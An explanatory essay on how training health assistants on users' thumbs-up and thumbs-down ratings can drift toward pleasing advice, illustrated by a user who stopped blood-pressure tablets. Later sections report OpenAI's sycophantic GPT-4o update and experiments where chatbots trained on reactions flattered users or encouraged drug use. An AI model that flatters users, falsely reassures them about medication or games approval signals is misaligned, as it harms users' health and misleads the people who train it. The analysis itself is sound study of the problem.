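# Training health assistants on thumbs-up and thumbs-down when users dislike advice that helps them

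## What does a thumbs-up or thumbs-down record?

Health assistants are apps and chatbots that advise people on exercise, smoking, medication and similar matters. Many show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to each message, and developers can train the software on these ratings so that later messages resemble the ones people liked. This costs almost nothing and lets the advice adapt to the people who use it. But people sometimes dislike advice that would help them and like advice that harms them, so software trained on their reactions can learn to give them advice they like instead of advice that would help them.

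Suppose a user asks a health assistant, "I stopped my blood-pressure tablets three weeks ago and I feel fine, is that all right?" A firm reply would tell the user to contact the prescriber or a pharmacist now about restarting. A reassuring reply would say that plenty of people take a break from their tablets and that feeling fine is a good sign. The firm reply matches ordinary medical guidance. The American Heart Association's *Managing High Blood Pressure Medications* advises patients never to cut back or quit without consulting a professional, even when they feel fine.

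Reassurance is not wrong for every user, though, since doctors do take some older patients off blood pressure drugs. Floriani, Minchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deprescribing antihypertensive medications in older people*, pooled randomised trials of reducing or stopping these drugs at age 65 and over. They found no clear difference in deaths (an odds ratio of 1.11, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.50) but about three times the odds of heart failure (3.16, from 1.53 to 6.55). The estimate for stroke was too imprecise to support a conclusion. Deprescribing means stopping under medical supervision, and the user in this case stopped alone. The firm reply is therefore "call" rather than "restart tonight", because calling suits both the patient who needs the tablets and the patient whose doctor would agree to drop them.

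A thumbs-down on the firm reply might mean that the user thinks the advice is wrong, accepts it but hates it, or has already phoned the doctor and resents the lecture. A thumbs-up on that reply shows that the user appreciated it, but not whether they rang the pharmacy. A thumbs-up on the reassuring reply probably means relief, and the user could still have a stroke two years later. A thumbs-down on it could come from someone who wanted a straight answer. The developer can't learn from any of these ratings how old the user is, what their blood pressure is, why they stopped or what they did next.

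Even when a thumbs-up or thumbs-down judges only the message, it can reflect several different reactions. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) collected reactions that people wrote down while chatting with a chatbot. Roughly 70 to 75% were plain approval, and the rest concerned relevance, presentation, scope or partial satisfaction. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), participants called a deliberately direct chatbot "blunt" and "rude", and some wanted to rebel against it, so a thumbs-down from them would be a complaint about its manners.

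### The basic terms

A *binary reaction* is a one-tap signal with two values, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down, that a user gives to a single message or reply. The *approval rate* is the share of reactions that are positive.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that generates text and that developers adjust by further training. Developers can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in that training in two ways. They can build a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts how a user would rate a reply, and then train the assistant to write replies with high predicted ratings. Or they can use a method such as *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO), which trains the language model directly on replies labelled good or bad. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that companies generally receive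 thumbs on single replies. KTO applies directly to such ratings, but standard reinforcement learning from human feedback does not, because it needs comparisons between replies to the same prompt.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Its opposite here is *honest advice*, which tells users what they need to know, accurately and in full, even when it is unwelcome. The reassuring reply to the user who stopped the tablets is a fairly pure case of sycophancy because it leaves out what that person most needs to hear.

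In *When AI Colludes* (2026), the psychiatrist Hina Tahseen compares training on users' reactions with a clinical error that psychiatrists call collusion, in which a clinician accepts a patient's unreliable account without checking it against observation or what other people report. A developer who trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings accepts millions of such accounts and usually has nothing to check them against.

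### Three standards of welfare

A user's reaction to a message can be misleading about their *welfare*, which is how well their life goes over time, as distinct from how the message feels when they read it. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the theories into those based on pleasure and pain, those based on the satisfaction of desires, and those that list goods such as knowledge or friendship. For a health assistant, three working standards cover most cases.

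- *Felt experience over time*: how the person's life feels to them, summed over months and years. Dizziness from a tablet counts, and so does life after a stroke.
- *Informed preference*: what the person would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought them through.
- *Measured health*: blood pressure, strokes, survival. This is narrower than any philosopher's list of goods. The Stanford entry treats health as a part of well-being that is "not plausibly taken to be all that matters".

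Each standard has a familiar weakness. A user whom the assistant has wrongly reassured may feel well for years, and if the stroke never comes, the false reassurance counts as a success by the felt standard. Gabriel (2020) observes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that informed preference does not rule out self-harm, because a fully informed person could still want almost anything. Measured health leaves out the burden of treatment on daily life.

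A man of 55 might stop taking his blood pressure tablets because they seem pointless, even though they caused no side effects, and now have a pressure of 180 over 100. All three standards favour getting him back to his doctor. A woman of 84 might stop because her tablets made her dizzy and tired. She feels better without them, but her blood pressure is higher, and on reflection she might want to restart them or stay off them. Blood Pressure UK leaves the decision whether to start such drugs to patients, once they have enough information. If both people give the firm reply a thumbs-down, the developer receives identical ratings, although his is a mistake by any of the standards and hers may be a sensible objection.

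### Why a reaction and welfare can part

**Present bias** is the habit of giving immediate costs and benefits too much weight against later ones. Mann, Möcker and Grosser (2019), in *Adherence to long-term prophylactic treatment*, built an economic model of it for conditions without symptoms, with high blood pressure as their main illustration. The patient bears a cost *c* now, in side effects, time and worry. In return the treatment raises the chance of staying well by Δp, and staying well instead of falling ill is worth Δu. The factor δ is an ordinary discount for having to wait one period. The factor β, between 0 and 1, is an extra discount on everything that does not happen right now. A patient who plans ahead will want to take the tablets if

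c ≤ δ × Δp × Δu

but when the day comes, the same patient takes them only if

c ≤ β × δ × Δp × Δu.

As an invented example, suppose the tablets raise the chance of staying well by 10 percentage points, staying well is worth 100 units, and δ is 0.9. The benefit is then worth 9 units and the burden of taking the tablets is 6 units, so the patient plans to take them. On the day, a β of 0.5 shrinks the benefit to 4.5 units, and the patient skips them. The user also reads and rates the firm reply on the day, with the phone call and the side effects immediately ahead. Mann and colleagues modelled pill-taking, not the rating of messages, so applying their model to ratings is an inference, though a small one.

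**Dislike of bad news** can lower a rating even when the user believes the message. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on how people judge those who bring them bad news. In one, participants rated a messenger as relatively unlikeable for announcing an unlucky result in a random draw. The effect was distinct from disagreement with the message and was stronger when the news was unexpected. For a user who feels fine, reading that stopping their medication has put them at risk is unexpected bad news. They may accept it and phone the pharmacist, but still click thumbs-down.

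**Effects the user cannot yet see** are missing from the rating. High blood pressure causes no symptoms on its own, according to the World Heart Federation's *Hypertension*, and a patient cannot notice a stroke that a tablet prevented. One clinician in *Patient and Practice Perspectives on Strategies for Controlling Blood Pressure* wished that the condition hurt, "because then patients would be buying". Williams and colleagues list this short-sightedness among the reasons user feedback misleads. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, notes that even when harm appears, people who regret acting on the chatbot's guidance may not come back to complain. In that analysis, conversations with a marked potential to distort a user's beliefs or choices also drew thumbs-up at a rate above the baseline, though the conversations that carry feedback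 are not a representative sample.

A thumbs-down can record **anger at the situation** rather than a fault in the advice. A user may have stopped a medication because the refills cost too much, and the clinic may have no appointment for a month. "Contact your prescriber" is then correct but infuriating. John and colleagues found that participants disliked the person who gave them bad news, but not mere bystanders, even though the messenger had no influence on the draw that decided the outcome. The dislike was associated with a belief that the messenger meant ill, and it weakened when participants learned that the messenger meant well. The messengers were people, so the experiments don't show whether users would resent a chatbot in the same way.

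**Mistaken beliefs** can make the wrong reply look like the accurate one. Many patients think they can feel their blood pressure. *Illness and treatment beliefs in Kathmandu valley Nepalis under hypertensive care* reports that only 9.2% of the 500 patients interviewed said they could not tell when it was high. Someone who believes this and feels fine will conclude that their blood pressure is fine and rate a reassuring reply as correct. *Reasons for non-compliance among patients with hypertension at Vanga Hospital* reports interviews in the Democratic Republic of Congo in which patients described stopping their tablets whenever they felt better. It is less clear how much such beliefs change behaviour in general. *Mode of Presentation of Hypertension in a Group of Hypertensive Patients* cites an earlier study in which 55% of patients with beliefs about symptoms had not kept to their prescription,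 compared with 25.7% of the others, but its own survey in Erbil, Iraq, found no significant link.

All of this explains how people could reject advice that would help them. Measuring how often they do requires trials and surveys.

### Who reacts

Most users never give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, rated about 0.6% of turns, in about 2% of conversations. Reactions are also rare in Meta's chat data. Satisfied and dissatisfied users press a feedback button more often than indifferent ones, according to *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025), so those who respond are not a random sample. *Non-response bias* is the error that results when people who respond differ from those who don't in what the developer wants to measure.

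The error can be large. Suppose a thousand users receive the firm advice about their tablets. Nine hundred are content, and 2% of them (18) click thumbs-up. The other hundred are annoyed, and 30% of them (30) click thumbs-down. The developer sees 48 reactions, 18 of them positive, and computes an approval rate of 37.5%, although 90% of the users were content.

The developer also cannot work out from the 48 clicks how many users were content. If 600 users had been content and 3% of them had clicked, and 400 had been annoyed and 7.5% of them had clicked, the result would again be 18 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. Comparing two replies does not solve the problem. If the reassuring reply leaves 950 users content and 50 annoyed, and they click at the same rates as in the original example, it gets 19 thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down, an approval rate of about 56%. The firm reply's rate is about 38%,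 so a 5-point difference in the share of content users becomes an 18-point difference in approval.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, state the general point formally. Let Y be 1 when a user is satisfied and R be 1 when the user reacts. The developer wants P(Y = 1), the share of all users who are satisfied, but the raw average of the reactions estimates P(Y = 1 | R = 1), the share among those who react. In their simulation, 62.5% of replies were good, but only 26% of reactions were positive because dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to react as satisfied ones. They chose that bias themselves, so the simulation shows what unequal clicking can do but doesn't measure how real users click. They also cite a deployed system with 34% positive feedback and an estimated true quality of 83%, a figure from their own earlier filing.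 Their statistical correction was off by 4 to 13 points when they supplied rough knowledge of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond, and by 22 to 33 points when they didn't.

Correcting for users who don't respond solves only half of the problem. If all 1,000 users answered, the developer would recover the 90% figure, but it would still measure only contentment with a message. With the same full response, the reassuring reply would score higher, at 95%.

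### Other signals

A five-point rating keeps some of the information that two buttons lose. A user who finds the firm reply correct but unpleasant can give it a three, whereas with two buttons they must approve, reject or stay silent. Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation illustrates the loss. They converted scores from 1 to 10 into a two-way label by cutting at 7, so every score from 7 to 10 became good and every score from 1 to 6 became bad. A finer scale doesn't correct for present bias or a false belief, because it records the same momentary judgement more precisely.

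In a comparison, one user sees two replies to the same question and picks the better one. If the user is furious with the clinic, the anger affects how they judge both replies, so some of its effect cancels out. A preference for the more comforting reply doesn't cancel out, because comfort is where the two replies differ. The user also still chooses before anything has happened to their health.

Continued use of an app has one advantage over all of these, which is that every user supplies it without pressing anything. It belongs to what Gabriel calls revealed preferences, the wants that people's behaviour shows. Gabriel objects that people choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or giving too little weight to the future. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same point about clicks, which need not benefit the person who makes them. The measure can even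 count good advice as a failure. In the blood-pressure case, a user who reads the firm reply, phones the pharmacist, restarts the tablets and no longer needs the app counts as a lost customer.

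## How does training on reactions change the advice?

Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a few of the assistant's replies, the developer turns those reactions into labels and trains the model on them, and the cycle repeats with the updated model's replies. Each round makes well-liked replies more common. If users prefer reassurance to a warning about their medication, each round also makes the warning rarer, even though nobody at the company decided to reduce it.

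### One round of the loop

Suppose the current model gives the user who stopped their tablets the firm reply 70% of the time and the reassuring reply 30% of the time. Thousands of users ask the same question, and nearly all of them read the answer without rating it.

The developer has to decide how to treat replies that get no reaction. One option is to discard them and train only on replies that got a thumb. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained on heart reactions to Meta's chatbot, labelling a reply 1 if it drew a heart and 0 otherwise, so getting no reaction counted against it. Only about 0.1% of messages drew a heart, and they repeated or favoured those examples until hearts made up 10% of a million training examples. A model trained on such labels learns how likely a reply is to draw a heart, not the approval rate among people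 who react. A correct but dull answer about tablets would score close to zero.

After the update, most new reactions are to whatever the new model says most often. Developers have a practical reason to keep refreshing their data, because newer data can increase use. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of Meta's character chatbots. They trained one model on prompts from conversations with the latest version and another on prompts from older versions. In a live test, "engagement depth", one of Meta's two measures of use, was 10.6% higher for the model trained on the newer prompts.

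Labeling mistakes can build up over rounds of training. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) retrained small language models every night on attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. One version of the program that read the users' reactions counted polite thanks for a failed attempt as success, and three of five runs collapsed after training on attempts mislabeled this way on the first night. Across 97 two-week runs, models tended to end up worse when a larger share of their training examples were failures (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering). These were shopping tasks with simulated users who wrote their reactions in words, so the results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in health apps.

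### Users who leave

The people in the data change too. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this with one equation for each group of users:

N(next round) = N(this round) × ν(R) + b

N is the number of users in the group, R is how badly the current model serves them, ν(R) is the share who stay (it falls as R rises), and b is the number of newcomers.

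Imagine an app with 1,000 users who want straight answers and 1,000 who want reassurance, and a model that has come to reassure everyone. Of the users who want reassurance, 90% stay each month and 90% approve of a typical message. Of those who want straight answers, 60% stay and 30% approve. Each group gains 100 newcomers a month. The group that wants reassurance stays at 1,000, while the other shrinks to 700, then 520, then 412, and finally settles at 250. If everyone reacts, the approval rate rises from 60% to about 72% after three months and eventually to 78%, even though the messages haven't changed. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) makes the same point about accuracy, which can improve overall because the badly served group has less and less weight in the average.

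Retraining makes this worse, because the shrinking group also supplies fewer labels. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but chance fluctuations were enough to unbalance them, and after 500 rounds of retraining almost no data came from one group. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) also finds conditions under which the gap between two groups widens with every round. There is less evidence from real people. Hashimoto and colleagues asked about 1,000 crowdworkers whether they would keep using an autocomplete keyboard, then simulated the later rounds because a live experiment would have cost too much.

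### Training on a reward model

The first main way to use the labels is to fit a reward model and then train the assistant on its score. The usual fitting method is *binary cross-entropy*, which Nie and colleagues use for their models of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. For each reply, the reward model outputs a probability q that the label will be positive, and it pays the penalty

−[s × log q + (1 − s) × log(1 − q)]

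where s is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the user clicks thumbs-up and 2.30 if the user clicks thumbs-down. If 45 of 100 reactions to the firm reply are positive, the average penalty is lowest at exactly q = 0.45. A perfectly fitted reward model is therefore a perfect predictor of approval. Nothing in the formula refers to the user's blood pressure.

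Real reward models are imperfect and use any cue that helps predict the label. Nie and colleagues found that users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when goodbyes and compliments are common, so a model fitted to those clicks favours flattery. Users also tended to skip the button after a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so the model scored long answers above clarifying questions. This would be a problem in the tablet case, where the assistant ought to ask about age, symptoms and the last blood-pressure reading. Nie and colleagues concluded that these scores were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, and used them only to help rank candidate replies for the training set. Their users were chatting with fictional characters, so the cues may differ in a health app.

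The developer next trains the assistant to earn high scores. Training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, measured by the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two models give every reply the same probability and grows as they diverge. If τ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

new probability = old probability × exp(score / τ) / Z

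where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the firm reply scores 0.45 and the reassuring one 0.85. With τ = 0.2, the odds of reassurance against firmness rise by a factor of exp(0.4 / 0.2), or about 7.4, and the share of reassuring replies goes from 30% to 76%.

If the developer measures the penalty from the latest model each time, it limits the change in each round but not the total. A second round with the same scores multiplies the odds by 7.4 again and brings the share to 96%. If the developer keeps measuring from the original model, the share stays at 76%. By the second round, the firm reply has also become so rare that few users can rate it.

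Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to work out when this training makes a model more sycophantic. Applied to the tablets, their result is

change in the share of reassuring replies = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share before training and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(score / τ) over the reassuring and the firm replies. With the numbers above it gives a rise of 46 points. If the starting model never reassures, p is zero and training has nothing to amplify. And because the exponential gives so much weight to high scores, a few extremely well-liked reassuring replies can raise the share even if the typical reassuring reply scores below the typical firm one.

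Shapira and colleagues also used public reward models to score agreeing and correcting answers to factual questions in which the user had stated a false belief. The agreeing answers got a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger pools, sycophancy rose on those prompts, but the same training signal reduced it on the rest, which were the majority. The part of their theory that traces the scores back to human judgements covers comparisons between replies, not thumbs. They conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as always happens with thumbs in an app.

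### Training on the labels with KTO

KTO does without a reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, define its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

L = E[λ_y − v(x, y)]

where

r(x, y) = log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

z₀ = KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

v(x, y) = λ_D × σ(β × (r(x, y) − z₀)) if the label is good

v(x, y) = λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − r(x, y))) if the label is bad.

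- x is the conversation so far, y is the reply, and E is the average over all labelled pairs.
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that reply. θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy, usually the model as it was before this training.
- r is positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.
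- z₀ is the reference point, a measure of how far the model has moved overall on x.
- σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.
- β sets how quickly that curve flattens out, with 0.1 as a common choice. It has no connection with the β of present bias.
- λ_D and λ_U are the weights for good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") labels. λ_y is whichever of them applies to the reply, and serves only to keep the loss from going below zero.

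The reference point comes from *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a baseline and feel losses more sharply. In KTO, the baseline keeps the model from improving much by making the same phrase more likely everywhere. If training makes the model more likely to write "that's a good sign" in answer to everything, r goes up for the reassuring reply, but z₀ goes up too, so the difference hardly changes. To reduce the loss, the model has to raise the probability of liked replies in particular. Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. They pair each prompt in a small batch with the reply to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero.

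The name can mislead because the "gains" and "losses" are changes in the probability of a reply. A large λ_U makes the model avoid replies that drew a thumbs-down, and doesn't represent a patient's fear of an outcome such as a stroke.

The separate weights, λ_D for good labels and λ_U for bad ones, compensate for unequal numbers of each. With n_D good labels and n_U bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that λ_D × n_D / (λ_U × n_U) is between 1 and 1.5. If there are ten bad labels for every good one, λ_U can be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. They suggest that tasks where avoiding harm matters more, such as preventing toxic replies, may need a ratio below 1.

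A developer might hope to protect the firm reply by adjusting these weights, but the loss doesn't allow it. At the start of training, the average push on a reply with approval rate p is proportional to

p × λ_D − (1 − p) × λ_U

and a positive value makes the reply more likely. With both weights at 1 and approval rates of 0.45 and 0.85, the push is −0.10 for the firm reply and +0.70 for the reassuring one. If each reply has 100 reactions, there are 130 good labels and 70 bad ones, and the recommended λ_D falls to between 0.54 and 0.81, which pushes the firm reply down harder. A λ_D above 1.22 would push both replies up, but the reassuring one further. For any positive weights, the expression rises with p, so the better-liked reply always gets the stronger push.

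KTO also gives little weight to labels that fit the current model badly. The push is strongest when r is close to z₀ and fades as the two move apart. With β at 0.1, a liked reply whose log-ratio is 50 below the reference point gets less than 3% of the maximum push. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this helps protect against mislabelled data, but warn that it may also keep the model from learning from hard but necessary examples. In a health assistant that has drifted far towards reassurance, the occasional thumbs-up for a warning could be one of those examples.

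In their experiments, KTO matched or beat a leading comparison-based method for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Most of the labels came from comparison data that they had split into good and bad replies, so the results show that KTO learns well from binary labels but not whether app users' thumbs are good labels. Williams and colleagues ran KTO repeatedly with simulated users and attribute the harm they observed to imperfect feedback rather than to KTO itself.

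### Adding a score for benefit

A reward model produces a number, and a developer can combine that number with others. Suppose clinicians grade a sample of replies, and the developer trains a second model to predict their grades as an estimate of benefit. The assistant then trains on

score = (1 − w) × benefit + w × approval

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on approval. Han and colleagues combined a heart-reaction score with scores for helpfulness and safety in a similar way, giving it a weight of 0.1 or 0.3.

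Suppose the firm reply has a benefit of 0.8 and an approval of 0.45, and the reassuring reply has a benefit of 0.2 and an approval of 0.85. The firm reply scores 0.6 higher on benefit and 0.4 lower on approval. With a weight of w on approval and 1 − w on benefit, its overall lead is 0.6 × (1 − w) − 0.4 × w = 0.6 − w. The reassuring reply therefore scores higher once w exceeds 0.6. A developer who sets w at 0.3 seems to be safely below that threshold.

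But the benefit model doesn't have the user's age or blood pressure, and the clinicians may have disagreed about similar cases, so its estimates could be 0.6 for the firm reply and 0.5 for the reassuring one. The firm reply's lead is then 0.1 × (1 − w) − 0.4 × w, or 0.1 − 0.5w, and the reassuring reply scores higher once w exceeds 0.2.

| Weight on approval | Benefit estimates | Firm reply | Reassuring reply |
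|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.695 | 0.395 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.605 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.555 | 0.655 |

In general, the reassuring reply scores higher when w, the weight on approval, exceeds the gap in estimated benefit divided by the sum of the benefit and approval gaps. The benefit gap shrinks towards zero as the benefit model becomes less certain, while approval is easy to measure and its gap stays clear. A weight that works where the benefit model is reliable can therefore fail elsewhere, because approval then determines the choice in the cases where the developer knows least about what would help. Ruling out any reply below a minimum benefit removes the trade-off with approval, but this also requires estimates that can distinguish the replies.

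### Why more data doesn't fix it

Noise is error that comes from chance, and it averages out over many reactions. With 100 reactions to the firm reply, the measured approval rate would typically miss the true 45% by about 5 percentage points. With 10,000, it would miss by about half a point. Bias is error in a consistent direction, and more reactions don't reduce it. If users like the reassuring reply for reasons unrelated to its benefit, ten thousand of them will like it for the same reasons as the first hundred. Error from who chooses to respond doesn't shrink with more reactions either.

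More data can even make the outcome worse. With only five reactions to each reply, the firm reply gets more thumbs-up by luck about 4% of the time, and the developer may keep it. With a hundred reactions to each, this almost never happens. Shapira and colleagues prove their results about biased reward learning for a reward model with unlimited data, so a shortage of labels can't cause the bias in their analysis.

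Reading the reactions more accurately has the same limit. In one of Kongsilp's tests, the simulated customers saw only the conversation and couldn't tell whether the assistant had completed the task. The program that judged their reactions read them correctly, but in 80% of the examples it passed on for training, the assistant had failed and the customer had thanked it. A user who feels fine three weeks after stopping their tablets is in much the same position, unable to tell whether the assistant's advice was good.

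### Goodhart's law

This problem is generally called *Goodhart's law*, after a remark about monetary policy that the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

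Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is too sweeping, since many measures remain useful as targets. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat a measure as the goal plus a gap, and examine how selecting ever harder for a high measure affects the goal. Further selection doesn't improve the goal in the weak form of the law, and damages it in the strong form. They prove that the outcome depends on how often extreme gaps occur. If extreme gaps are much more common than extremely good outcomes, a reply with a very high score probably got it because of a large gap.

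El-Mhamdi and Hoang assumed that the gap is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption, which matters here because comfort often runs against benefit. When the goal and the gap both follow bell curves, each extra unit of the measure brings on average

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

units of the goal. Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the gap, and c is their covariance, which is negative when large gaps go with poor outcomes. They prove that when the goal varies more than the gap, selecting for the measure keeps improving the goal, even though the correlation between the two fades among the highest scores. They call this the benign case.

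The tablet example is not benign. The firm reply scores 0.6 higher on benefit, while the gap between approval and benefit is 1.0 larger for the reassuring reply. If the two replies are equally common, a is 0.09, b is 0.25 and c is −0.15. The formula then gives −1.5, so each additional 0.1 of approval lowers benefit by 0.15. Two replies don't form a bell curve, but for two points the formula gives the slope of the line between them.

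Nie and colleagues ran into Goodhart's law while pursuing a different goal, getting people to use their chatbot more. They trained it on scores that were supposed to predict use. A reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons, a jump from before, but engagement fell. After that they aimed to keep this share below 65%. They noticed the failure because Meta measures engagement in every live test, a warning that an app would not have if it never measured its users' health.

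### When training on reactions is harmless

Training on reactions does no harm when approval and benefit rank the model's possible replies in the same order. Suppose the assistant can give only three answers to the tablet question: a firm reply with a clear explanation (benefit 0.85, approval 0.60), a blunt firm reply (0.80 and 0.45) and a rambling one that never reaches the point (0.50 and 0.30). The two rankings match, so the model picks the clear explanation at every value of w, and users' reactions have taught it to write better. The rankings no longer match if the reassuring reply is added, because it has the highest approval (0.85) and the lowest benefit (0.2).

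The condition therefore depends on which replies are available as well as on the users. It probably holds for many of the things people react to, such as clarity, relevance, length and whether the assistant answered the question. It is likely to fail where the honest answer is unwelcome. It can also hold at first and fail later, because training changes what the model is likely to say. If a model almost never gives false reassurance, users have almost none to approve of, but they can reward it once it starts to appear.

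A developer could check the condition by having clinicians rank several replies to the same question by benefit and comparing their ranking with the approval rates. The replies have to answer the same question, since a correlation between approval and benefit across different questions could simply reflect that some questions have pleasant answers.

### Across users and within one user

A similar mistake is possible with users. For example, Ana and Ben might each get as many firm reminders about their tablets as soothing ones. Ana has mild side effects and a doctor she trusts, while Ben has neither.

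| User | Reminder | Approval | Days on which they take the tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Firm | 70% | 95% |
| Ana | Soothing | 90% | 85% |
| Ben | Firm | 30% | 65% |
| Ben | Soothing | 50% | 55% |

On average, Ana approves of 80% of her reminders and takes her tablets on 90% of days, while Ben approves of 40% and takes his on 60%. But for each of them, the reminder with an approval rate 20 percentage points higher lowers the share of days on which they take their tablets by 10 percentage points. The correlation across users comes from Ana's easier circumstances, and more soothing messages wouldn't make Ben's circumstances easier. Someone who compared only the two users' averages might train the app to maximise approval, which would lead both of them to take their tablets less often.

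Han and colleagues chose heart reactions as their training signal partly because of a correlation across users. Among new users of Meta's chatbot, a share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis adjusted for first-day chatbot use and other factors, but it compared different people, and cheerful or enthusiastic people may both give more hearts and stay longer. It therefore can't show that rewriting a message to attract hearts would make the same person stay.

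Health data can also show one pattern within a person and another between people. *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions* reports that people had a greater loss of interest, a symptom of depression, when they used fewer apps than was usual for them. Between people, the association was in the opposite direction and was not statistically significant. A monitoring tool based on comparisons between people would have missed this warning sign. *Impact of a Momentary Mindfulness Intervention on Rumination, Negative Affect* notes that an effect within a person need not match the difference between people, and that researchers have to test how far one carries over to the other.

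Following one person over time doesn't by itself show what effect a message has. If the app sends Ben firm reminders mainly after he has missed several days of pills, the reminders will coincide with poor pill-taking even if they help. To measure that effect, the developer has to vary the messages the same person receives, preferably at random, and record something other than whether the person liked them.

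## What happened when chatbots were trained on users' reactions?

In 2025, OpenAI and Meta each reported training a widely used chatbot partly on users' reactions. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and withdrew the updated model within days because it flattered people. Meta rewarded a model for getting heart reactions. The model got more hearts, but it became less helpful by Meta's own measure and began saying goodbye for no reason. In a 2024 experiment, Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot using only simulated users' reactions as the reward, and it encouraged drug use. None of these systems was a health assistant, but in two of the three cases real or simulated users brought up stopping their medication.

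### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT in early 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company updates such a model by first training it to imitate good replies, then training it to earn high scores from several reward signals. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

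The new model did well on almost every check before its release. Results were generally good in OpenAI's automated tests and in its A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new model and compare their behaviour with that of other users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers had made many candidate versions and tried a handful on users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day.

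These A/B tests were a weak check on the new reward, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down were among the things they measured. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on their clicks will flatter them, and they will click thumbs-up again in the test.

OpenAI also has people try each model by hand, and some of them had doubts about HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI describes the warning more mildly, saying that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off and that several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy that could have settled the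 matter, and OpenAI gave more weight to the model's good metrics than to a few people's impressions.

The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Users complained at once, and by Sunday the company agreed with them. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

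Test users liked HH but the public hated it, perhaps partly because people's reactions change over time. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) warns that novelty can distort A/B tests of chatbots. Users change their behaviour as they get used to a model, so an early result may not last. For example, a compliment that pleases someone at first can grate a few days later. OpenAI's first statement about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), similarly said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But the people who complained publicly were a self-selected group, and the average user may have gone on liking HH.

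### Praise for stopping medication

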